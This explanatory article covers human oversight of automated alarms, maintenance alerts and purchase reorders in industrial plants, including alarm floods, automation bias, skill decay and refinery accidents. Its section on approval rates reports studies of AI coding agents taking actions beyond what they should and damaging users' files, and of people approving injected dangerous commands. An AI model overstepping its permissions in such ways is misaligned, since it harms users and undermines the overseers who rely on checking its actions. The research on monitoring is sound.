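# Human oversight of automated alerts, escalations and reorders in industrial plants

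## What do automated systems decide in a plant, and where do people come in?

Industrial plants such as refineries, paper mills, pharmaceutical works and electronics factories run largely on automatic decisions. Software keeps a vessel at its set temperature, flags a measurement that has drifted, and works out when the store needs more raw material. Human oversight of these decisions covers who receives the software's messages, who may refuse what it proposes, and who reviews the record afterwards.

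An alert is any automatic message meant to draw a person's attention. An escalation passes a decision or problem to someone with more authority or expertise, as when a technician who is unsure about a machine refers it to the maintenance manager. A reorder buys more of a material that is running low. In each case, the system acts when a measurement, probability or cost reaches a set value, called a threshold. Somebody chose that value, often years ago, and much of the argument about oversight is about whether they chose well and whether anyone has reviewed it since.

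### The layers of a plant

NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "operational technology" for programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world. Engineers usually draw a plant's systems as a stack, with machinery at the bottom and business software at the top. One common version is the Purdue model.

The lowest layer consists of control loops. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve or a heater reduces the difference. On a plastic-moulding machine, a probe measures the barrel's temperature, and if the barrel is too cool, the controller gives the heater more power. The cycle may repeat every second or faster, and a large plant can have thousands of such loops. The operator, who watches and adjusts the process, usually from a control room, chooses the set points and steps in when a loop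 cannot keep the reading close to its set point.

Operators come in when an alarm sounds. An alarm is an alert that signals a fault or deviation needing a timely response, such as a loss of cooling water. A message that a batch has finished is an alert but not an alarm. Plants try to maintain this distinction through alarm rationalisation, a documented review, covered by industry standards, of whether each alarm is needed, what limit should trigger it and what the operator must do when it sounds. Even so, one failure can set off many alarms at once. When they arrive faster than an operator can handle, commonly more than ten in ten minutes, engineers call this an alarm flood.

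An interlock is an automatic safety function that stops equipment when a measurement crosses a hard limit, without waiting for anyone to act. If the flame in a furnace goes out, for example, the interlock shuts the fuel valve. Designers try to have an alarm sound early enough for a person to fix the problem before the interlock acts. That person's work can be hard. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators interpret alarms, procedures, piping diagrams, interlocks and trends, then decide how to bring the plant to a safe mode without triggering a shutdown. Recovery from faults still relies heavily on operators, especially when a fault falls outside the logic that engineers programmed in advance.

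Many operators rarely use the systems above the control-room level. Production software, often called a manufacturing execution system, records which job runs on which machine and the output. Condition-monitoring software tracks machine health through vibration, temperature and similar signals, and a maintenance system holds technicians' work orders for repairs. At the top, the planning system holds customer orders, stock records and suppliers' delivery times, and issues purchase orders.

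Automated decisions take effect more slowly the further they are from direct control of the machines. A control loop acts within a second or so, an alarm may give the operator minutes to respond, an alert about wear can leave days or weeks, and ordered goods may take a month to arrive. But more time does not always lead to better checking, because a planner works from records, cannot see or hear the machines, and may not discover a mistake in an order for weeks.

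### A pump bearing and an order for resin

Picture a plant that moulds plastic housings. A pump circulates cooling water through the moulds, and one of its bearings may be starting to wear. The path from sensor to repair would look much like the one that Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe in the process industry. A sensor on the pump measures vibration and sends recordings to a database, either on a schedule or because a reading looked abnormal. Software then computes features of each recording, such as the strength of the vibration at the frequencies that a damaged bearing of that shape would produce. Nobody could read every recording, so analysts set rules for each component, typically a threshold on one of these features. When a reading crosses the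 threshold, a message goes to an analyst. (Löwenmark and colleagues speak of alarms here. Since the message goes to an analyst and not to an operator, alert is the better word.)

The analyst looks at the signal and its history, then either dismisses the alert or writes a note and a work order. The software cannot judge well how bad the damage is, how long the bearing will last, or whether to wait for the next planned stop. If the analyst thinks the pump should stop today, a manager decides, because stopping the pump also stops the moulding line.

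The monitoring systems catch most real faults, but Löwenmark and colleagues put the share of informative alarms below 20 per cent. Loose cables and failing sensors cause some of the others. Their work draws on interviews with analysts at two process companies in northern Sweden and at an international equipment supplier, so the share could well differ at another plant. In the case of the pump, a technician could mistakenly open up a healthy bearing, or a worn bearing could be missed and seize, stopping the line without warning.

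The second decision concerns the plastic resin that the same plant buys by the truckload. The planning system keeps a stock record by adding each delivery and subtracting the resin that each production run should have used. When the record falls to the reorder point, the stock level at which the plant places a new order, the system drafts a purchase order with a quantity and a date. A planner may then approve, change or reject the draft. A change or rejection is called an override.

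The planner may have good reasons to change an automated reorder. For example, a large customer may have hinted that it will cancel, the supplier may close for two weeks in August, or last week's scrap may be missing from the stock record, so that the silo holds less resin than the screen shows. The planner may also be wrong and order extra resin out of nervousness. Too little resin stops the line, while too much ties up money and storage space, sometimes for months.

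### Scripts, models and AI agents

The pump alert and the resin order could each come from a simple system or a complicated one. The simplest is a script, a response fixed in advance, either as rules that software runs or as a written procedure that a person follows. Two examples are "if vibration stays above the limit for ten seconds, alert the analyst" and "when stock reaches the reorder point, order one truckload". Anyone can read a script and predict what it will do, but it will respond the same way even when its writer would have wanted something else.

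A statistical or optimising model computes its answer from data. It might estimate the probability that the bearing fails within a month, or find the order quantity with the lowest expected cost given past demand and late deliveries. The output is usually a number, which a person or a script then has to turn into an action. Because engineers fitted the model to data from the plant as it was, its estimates can become wrong if the plant changes its pump, products or suppliers, with no sign of the problem on the screen.

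An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal, choosing its own steps rather than following ones written beforehand. An agent asked about the pump might fetch last month's recordings, search the maintenance history for similar bearings, read what analysts wrote about them and draft a work order. Löwenmark and colleagues built such agents for analysts, with tools that return the plant's hierarchy of machines, past notes and sensor recordings. They wanted analysts to be able to ask one or a few questions instead of searching through hundreds of recordings and notes. The agents have no robust model of how a fault will develop. They suggest when to do maintenance by interpolating from similar past cases, and their designers treat the suggestion mainly as a sign of severity. An experienced analyst helped evaluate the system, and the results are preliminary.

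A plant may combine all of these. Vyas and colleagues propose having a language model suggest how to recover from a fault. A separate validator, made of formal rules or a simulation of the process, then checks every suggestion and decides whether it may reach the equipment.

### Four stages, and three positions for a person

How much a system does is separate from what kind of system it is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, and designers can automate each to a different extent. In the two examples, the stages work as follows.

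| Stage | Pump bearing | Resin |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensor records vibration | System updates the stock record |
| Analysing it | Software estimates wear | Software projects when stock will run out |
| Choosing a response | System recommends an inspection at the next stop | System proposes a quantity and a date |
| Carrying it out | System issues the work order | System sends the order to the supplier |

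The degree of automation is how much of this noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does. At the pump, the machine does most of the noticing but usually little of the deciding, because an analyst judges the severity. Resin ordering can run through all four stages with no person involved.

*Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, divides the last two stages more finely, into ten levels. At the first level, the system offers no help. At the next three, it offers a complete set of options, a short list, and a single suggestion, respectively. At the fifth, it acts once the user approves; at the sixth, it acts unless the user vetoes within a limited time; and at the seventh, it acts first and informs the user afterwards. At the eighth, it informs the user only on request; at the ninth, it does so only if it determines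 that this is necessary; and at the tenth, it acts with no human intervention.

The levels in the middle matter most for oversight, and they differ in what happens when nobody is paying attention. Under approval, an unread resin order is never sent, and the line may run out. Under a veto, the order goes to the supplier when the time expires. With review afterwards, the order has already gone, and the planner can only try to cancel it or correct the reorder point for next time. Review afterwards may be fine for a routine truckload of resin, but it is no use for an action that nobody can undo.

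The FAA advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. This advice fits a bearing with a doubtful vibration reading much better than it fits an interlock. An interlock takes a high-stakes action without human approval, but it normally covers a case in which engineers have already decided that stopping is the safe thing to do, so there is little uncertainty.

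These schemes describe a design better than they predict behaviour. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what observers find in real settings. Writing "operator approves" into a plant's design establishes who holds the authority, but the operator may still approve proposals without reading them.

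### Words for what goes wrong

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precaution while the system is silent. The pump analyst complies by opening the signal after an alert, and relies on the system by leaving pumps alone when there is no alert. Both are sensible if the system is good. Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less because there are so many or because they are often irrelevant, and it weakens compliance first.

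An omission error means missing a problem because the automation did not report it. Suppose the vibration sensor on a pump has come loose and its signal has settled at a low, steady value. No alert arrives, so the analyst leaves the pump off the inspection list, and the bearing seizes. A commission error means following automated advice that is wrong. For example, a delivery of resin reached the silo but not the stock record, so the system proposes another truckload, and the planner approves it although the silo is full.

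Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, a planner who used to compare the stock record with the silo gauge every week stops after a period without errors, although the record still goes wrong every month or two. Infrequent checks are reasonable if the system's error rate is low enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Operators in many control rooms routinely work under these conditions.

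Automation bias means letting automated advice replace one's own weighing of the evidence. For example, a screen rates a bearing as healthy, a technician reports that it is hot and noisy, and the analyst goes with the screen without opening the recording. The FAA describes this as using automation as a rule of thumb, and adds that rules of thumb usually work well. It lists omission and commission errors as results of automation bias. An error alone does not prove bias, since an analyst who weighs all the evidence can still be wrong. Researchers have tried to measure in experiments how often people follow advice that the available evidence contradicts.

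### What AI agents do in factories in 2026

Much of the public information about AI agents in factories comes from the companies that sell them. NVIDIA (2026), which supplies software for such agents, describes their use at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, which makes more than a thousand products a year and often has to change over its lines. When a rush order comes in, agents gather and analyse information on their own, running simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supply levels and line set-ups, so a planner does not have to query each system by hand. Developers define which decisions require an operator's review when they configure the software, so another factory could choose differently. NVIDIA says the system can cut costs by up to 20 per cent, but this is a vendor's upper limit and gives little idea of the typical saving.

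The agent at a Bayer pharmaceutical plant has a narrower job. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article based on 2026 interviews and sponsored by the software company HighByte, reports that the agent fetches production reports on request, which staff previously had to enter the clean room to get. Engineers wrote the agent's tools so that it can request only certain data with certain parameters.

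HighByte also sells an agent that helps configure its data software and has manual, assisted and autonomous modes. In the assisted mode, the one in production use, the agent proposes changes that cover roughly 80 per cent of the configuration work, and the operator accepts or rejects each one. HighByte's technology chief, Aron Semle, said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it." IIoT World does not report how many proposals operators reject, so it is hard to tell whether they review them carefully or accept them out of habit.

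Technicians at Rockwell Automation's site in Singapore use an AI assistant when a machine stalls. Lim (2026), in *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how*, an article on Microsoft's own news site, reports that the assistant draws on workers' expert knowledge, data from the company's manufacturing software and the machines' manuals. One engineering assistant, Mangleswaran Mahalingam, used to leaf through hundreds of pages to find an error code and its recommended fix. Technicians still get the machine running again themselves, using the information the AI assistant finds. The site also has other kinds of AI, from established machine learning to new agentic systems, according to IndustryWeek's *Rockwell's Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026).

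Cybersecurity agencies have urged caution about bringing AI closer to the equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate dated December 2025, lists risks that include process models drifting over time and safety processes being bypassed. The guidance ends with a section on human decision-making and failsafe mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

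On 3 December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration, not a factory deployment, of an agent that writes code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run many control loops and machines. The agent works on site with no outside connection, and a separate program restricts which files, networks, credentials and systems it can reach. Rockwell says these limits are harder to override or bypass because they sit outside the agent. They don't check whether the code is right for the machine, so an engineer would still have to do that before the code runs.

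## How does the work of operators, planners and managers change?

When software takes over a routine decision, the people who used to make it usually check the software's work and deal with the cases it cannot handle. They often remain responsible for the results.

Before automatic control, an operator in a process plant adjusted valves and heaters by hand for much of the shift, and learned from each adjustment how the process responded. Control loops now make most of these adjustments. In some refineries and chemical plants, optimising software also calculates the set points, and the operator accepts or rejects them. The operator spends much of the remaining time watching screens, answering alarms and talking to field operators, who walk around the plant and can hear a noisy pump or smell a leak. Start-ups and recovery from faults often remain manual.

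A planner at the moulding plant used to go through the stock list every morning and decide what to buy. With automatic reordering, most resin orders go out without review, and the planner sees only exceptions, such as a supplier who cannot deliver or an order far larger than usual. Will Dutton of the software company UiPath calls this managing by exception in *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, a 2026 trade article in Manufacturing Today. He says there is no single rule for how much to automate, though companies with high volumes and low margins may be comfortable automating more. The exceptions are harder on average than the old workload because the easy orders are gone. The planner also has less feel for what is normal because they no longer see the ordinary orders.

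Managers used to pick up problems by walking the floor and talking to the shift. Once software decides what to escalate, a manager may see only the problems that crossed a threshold. If all five escalations in a month are genuine, the system looks good, but the manager still doesn't know whether it failed to escalate other faults. To find out, the manager has to check, for example by reading some of the alerts that staff closed without escalating them.

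### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about process plants, explains why this kind of job can be harder than it looks. Bainbridge argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators get these tasks by default, not because people are good at them, and the tasks tend to include the difficult ones.

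The operator also loses practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Because skill fades without use, an operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when the automation fails. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

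An operator who takes over from the automation also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly gets no such time, and needs more skill than usual because a takeover usually means that something is wrong. Telling the operator to call a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, since the supervisor is out of practice too.

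Bainbridge held that nobody, however motivated, can effectively watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore have to rely on alarms for monitoring, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check each decision of a computer that works faster than they do and uses more variables. At best they can judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

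In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge called the job of monitoring an automated process "very boring but very responsible". At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give operators so little practice.

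### How quickly do people lose skills?

Some of the clearest measurements of how skills fade without practice come from students. For *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The students had to set valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes, and their training took about two hours. A quarter of them then had no practice for two weeks. In the simplest version of the task, that group went from making 11 per cent of the possible mistakes to 53 per cent. In the two harder versions, the figure rose from about a quarter to about two thirds. Students who had a half-hour practice session during the two weeks made 26 to 35 per cent of the possible mistakes at the end.

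The rise somewhat overstates the forgetting because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts after training with the first attempt two weeks later. Comparing students with and without extra practice is fairer, since both groups took the same final test, and the difference is still large. But the students had only two hours of training, which is very different from twenty years of work in a control room. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022), a review of 58 studies, includes experience among the factors that can reduce skill loss.

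Klostermann and colleagues also describe a chemical plant where Hurricane Harvey caused a fire. The plant had flooded before, but none of the experienced operators could remember how severe the flooding had been, and they did not recognise the danger. Automation does not fully explain a lapse like this, because severe floods are rare in manual plants too, and nobody gets much practice at dealing with them.

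For experienced professionals, better evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors' unaided performance fell after AI arrived. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI software to help detect growths. In the three months before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures, compared with 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop.

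The drop may have more to do with attention than with skill. According to a 2026 Scientific American report, the Polish researchers suggested that constant exposure to such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. Three months seems a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. A plant with the same problem would need to know the cause, because extra practice might restore a lost skill but do little for an operator who has stopped looking closely.

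### What do experienced people do while they watch?

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth's laboratory research on vigilance, published in 1950. People in such experiments watch for rare signals and have little else to do. Control room work is more varied, and experienced staff may have learned to pace themselves.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied how signallers on the British railways work with an automatic system that sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. Signallers watch the system and step in when they disagree, usually by setting a route themselves before it does or by disabling it on one section of track. The system does not show in advance which route it will choose. The researchers observed 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the system, in 24 sessions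 of 90 minutes, and noted every five seconds what they were doing.

On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of their time monitoring and 9 per cent intervening. Another 22 per cent was quiet time, when they chatted, read or made tea, and most of the rest went on planning and communication. Quiet time ranged from 4 to 66 per cent between individuals. Even signallers who worked the same desk at the same time of day, with nearly identical traffic, behaved differently. But all of them kept returning to the screens, and nobody left the desk for as long as three minutes.

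Much of the monitoring was passive, with the signaller sitting back in the chair. Signallers often stepped in after monitoring this way, so they must still have been taking something in. Balfe and colleagues suggest that switching between relaxed and active watching may be a good way for experts to save effort. This counts against the idea that a watcher's attention simply fades. It does not refute Bainbridge, though, because trains are always moving, so a signaller always has something to look at. The study also did not measure missed problems, so it cannot show whether the signaller with 66 per cent quiet time did a worse job.

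In a questionnaire on trust, the signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they trusted the system and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not clearly differ in how competent they rated the system, although laboratory studies have usually found that reliability and competence matter most for trust. The comparison involved 13 people and 19 statements, so chance could account for some of the differences. It is also unclear whether understanding the system leads people to leave it alone, or whether people who leave it alone never discover what they have misunderstood.

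A railway signaller deals with separate, visible events on a published timetable, and can change one route while the system runs the others. In a chemical plant, by contrast, a fault may build up slowly and unseen inside a vessel, and a control loop may hide the fault by correcting for it until the loop reaches its limit. Adjusting one part of the process by hand may also upset others. The finding about understanding could well apply to plants, but the split between watching, acting and quiet time probably would not.

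### The case for handing over the work

Automation can also free people to do more useful work. For example, a planner at the Siemens factory in Erlangen could use the time that agents save on rush orders to find a second supplier for a scarce part.

Bainbridge reviewed evidence that taking work away from people can help them. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do, performance was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots reported planning in more depth when the autopilot was on during an aircraft emergency, perhaps because it left them free to think. They reported planning in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions. The same automation can therefore help or hinder thinking, depending on what else the person has to do.

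Automating control does not necessarily make the job more stressful. A preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues found that operators of highly controllable processes reported less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automation. This correlation does not show that better control caused the better health.

The signallers in Balfe's study all agreed that their system performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption, when they would have needed it most. An aid can also add to the workload. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's work too.

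### Approving one proposal after another

AI agents can create a lot of checking for planners. Manufacturing Today describes a system that reviews production plans and supplier constraints overnight. By morning it has a long queue of recommendations, all waiting for a person to approve them. Reading each one properly keeps the plant waiting, but approval means little if the planner just clicks through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 post about the AI company's coding agent, uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Nobody can overlook an approval prompt, as they might a rare fault on a screen, but responding to it can become a habit.

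The AI researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper based on other people's research. They cite studies of automation bias and accounts from users who found it hard to stay engaged. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming an agent would follow its plan. There is also early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity.

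From this, Mitchell and colleagues infer that continued work with agents erodes the judgement needed to oversee them. That is plausible, but much of their evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, often briefly, rather than people who checked an agent's work over many months. A developer might also take shortcuts for lack of time rather than loss of ability.

A more recent experiment, *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), tested part of the claim. Twenty minutes after a single writing session, people who had been told to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse without it than people who had never used it. People who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did no worse than those who had never used it. The order of work may therefore matter more than whether people use AI. A planner who estimates the resin order before seeing the system's figure might keep more skill than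 one who only clicks "approve", but an effect after twenty minutes is weak evidence about years of work.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, a tired person's quick "yes" counts as a success. Training might then favour confident, easily skimmed proposals, which people would check even less. The loop can arise only if someone uses the approvals as training data or as a measure of success, so a plant could ask its supplier whether anyone does.

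Some expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions while a plan of many steps is under way. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. The reply is that explanations can be wrong, and that tired people rarely study them closely. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows how large the effect would be in a particular job.

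### What can approval rates show?

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. The figure alone cannot prove this, because most requests are probably safe, and users who refused only the dangerous ones could also approve 97 per cent.

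In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor, one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

These results support a product change that Anthropic was promoting, which replaced most requests with the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The fall during a session fits approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

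In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-approval group saw 238 requests for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, and approved 40.3 per cent of them. They refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did, but the tasks and requests differed, so neither figure shows how careful people are in general.

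The information in an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A planner would face a similar difficulty with a reorder proposal that gave the quantity of resin but left out the stock level and expected demand. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often review prevented damage.

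All these figures come from computer work, mostly coding, so a plant should not assume they apply to it. A planner may see twenty proposals a day instead of hundreds, know the suppliers personally and have to explain an expensive mistake. But returning a truckload of resin is harder than undoing a code change, which a developer can often test first. A high approval rate in a plant could mean that the agent is good or that nobody is checking. To tell which, the plant has to know how many of the approved proposals were wrong.

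### Who answers for a decision that nobody saw?

When a planner approves an order, the record shows who approved it. But many automated decisions never reach a person, including orders the system sends by itself and alerts it does not raise. If the vibration from a pump bearing stays just below the alert threshold until the bearing seizes, the analyst never sees the recording and cannot fairly answer for the missed alert. The people who chose the threshold and decided how often to review it can.

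Manufacturing Today argues that a named business owner must remain responsible for each area of decisions, even if a system does most of the routine work and the owner doesn't review every order. The proposal is sensible, but the article draws largely on executives of companies that sell automation and gives no evidence that plants with named owners make fewer mistakes. For the role to do more than determine who is blamed for mistakes, the owner would need the authority to change the threshold and records of the information the system had when it acted. The article also calls for such records.

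Responsibility can also become unclear during a shift. Bainbridge cites a warning by Enstrom and Rouse that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise the same problems arise as in a human team that has not agreed who does what. For example, an operator may rely on a tank's high-level alarm, while the engineer who set it assumed that the operator would be watching the tank.

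The people who design and install a system also make decisions that its users never see. Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, but that people who had collected figures on these errors were reluctant to publish them. Mitchell and colleagues say that the burden of overseeing AI agents falls almost entirely on users, although developers and the organisations that deploy the agents control much of what users can see and how much time they have. A manager who gives a planner ten seconds for each order and no view of the silo should share responsibility for a bad order.

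## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

An alert protects a plant only if someone notices it and thinks it is worth acting on. People stop responding mainly because alerts arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, or because so many turn out to be irrelevant that people no longer expect the next one to matter.

A plant can have too many alerts without having many false ones, and vice versa. When a large compressor trips, a hundred alarms may sound within minutes, and the operator cannot read them all even if each correctly reports a pressure or flow outside its limit. The vibration analyst at the moulding plant may have plenty of time for each alert but find that nearly all of them come from healthy bearings. A second operator, or a display that groups related alarms, would help with the compressor, but the analyst needs better sensors or a better detection rule instead.

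### Where the alarm-rate benchmarks come from

The usual benchmarks for alarm rates come from a 1999 guide by EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment. In normal running, an operator should receive fewer than one alarm every ten minutes on average, though one to two is manageable. After a major upset, no more than ten should arrive in the first ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) gives the full scale. Its study team filled two gaps EEMUA had left with the labels "possibly over-demanding" and "possibly hard to cope with".

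| Alarms in ten minutes | As an average in normal running | Just after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
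| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive; the operator will very likely abandon the system |

Research played a smaller part in setting these numbers than readers might expect from their precision. According to Emerson, which sells control systems, EEMUA and the later standards bodies based their targets largely on the practical experience of the companies on their committees. The targets were also much stricter than common practice. A survey for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had found an average of about five alarms in ten minutes. According to a presentation by Honeywell (2009), another maker of control systems, some experienced engineers thought neither EEMUA target was realistic.

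EEMUA published its limit for upsets before researchers had tested it. In 2004 Reising, Downs and Bayn used video recordings of operators handling upsets in a realistic training simulator. They noted what the operators did about alarms, how often and for how long, and estimated that an alarm takes about 49 seconds of an operator's time. Earlier work on mental workload suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

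This agrees well with the benchmark, but 49 seconds is an average. An operator may deal with one alarm at a glance and need 15 minutes and two phone calls for another. EEMUA warned that even fewer than ten alarms may be difficult if several need a complex response. An operator who copes with ten alarms in ten minutes may not be able to keep that up for an hour.

Experiments that varied the alarm rate point to a similar limit. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes one in which the rate had no effect on students' responses up to ten alarms in ten minutes. Their responses slowed somewhere between ten and 20, though less when the screen grouped alarms by priority. At 20, they answered the high-priority alarms faster by letting the low-priority ones wait, which is what a plant would want. But the sessions lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were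 high priority.

*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, a study of displays for pipeline control rooms, also found that results at 20 alarms in ten minutes differed significantly from those at every lower rate tested. It recommends no more than one alarm a minute. The two accounts are so alike that they may describe the same experiment, so counting them as separate confirmations would be unwise. Ten alarms in ten minutes seems a reasonable planning figure, but nothing in this evidence suggests that operators suddenly start to fail above that rate.

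### How many alarms do operators actually get?

Reising and Montgomery collected alarm records from 37 consoles, each covering the part of a plant that one operator normally runs. The consoles belonged to refining and petrochemical companies, mostly in North America, in a consortium with Honeywell. They averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, and half the consoles were below about 1.8. Around a third met the target of less than one, and roughly another quarter had between one and two.

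During upsets, however, 35 of the 37 consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 20 alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. The two that never exceeded 20 may have had no serious upset while the companies were collecting data.

The averages cover whole months, including shutdowns and upsets, so they overstate the rate in normal running. But the companies found it easier to supply data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. The figures are also more than twenty years old.

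A high alarm rate results partly from how engineers set up the system. At one site in the study, two older units had up to seven times the alarm rate of two newer units that ran similar processes. Engineers had reviewed all the alarms on the newer units and hardly any on the older ones. The newer units had lower alarm rates even though one of them tripped completely during the three months, while the older units ran steadily.

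An average alarm rate can look acceptable even when operators are flooded with alarms. A console with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them arrive in the same quarter of an hour. According to an article in Chemical Engineering, alarms commonly reach hundreds per ten minutes and stay at that rate for hours.

A fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees on 20 September 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists an alarm flood as one of four safety issues. The control-room operators received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, an average of more than 50 every ten minutes. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, gives the peak as 281 in ten minutes.

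During those hours, several units were in trouble and vessels were overfilling. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into the fuel gas system. Two employees eventually released the contents of a vessel to the ground, and the vapour caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the excessive alarms contributed to delays and errors in dealing with the overflow. This is a judgement about one accident and can't be tested, but it fits the simulator estimate. At 49 seconds each, the alarms would have needed about 50 hours of one operator's time. The Board has since asked the ISA, which publishes the American alarm standard, to add targets for individual alarm floods, including their duration and peak rate.

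### The Milford Haven explosion

The accident that drew the most attention to alarm floods happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed the refinery that morning, and lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut down most of the other units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and it exploded about five hours later. HSE investigated the accident and published the official report in 1997.

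A valve that should have let liquid out of one of the cracker's vessels had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, and the vessel vented into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The liquid overfilled a flare system drum designed to catch small amounts, then surged into a corroded pipe and broke it. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and a flame ignited them. Twenty-six people were hurt, none of them seriously. It was a Sunday, and more people would have been nearby on a working day.

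In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. At 49 seconds per alarm, they would have needed almost two hours even if they had split the alarms between them. They had to acknowledge the alarms as well as understand them, so much of their effort went into clearing the list.

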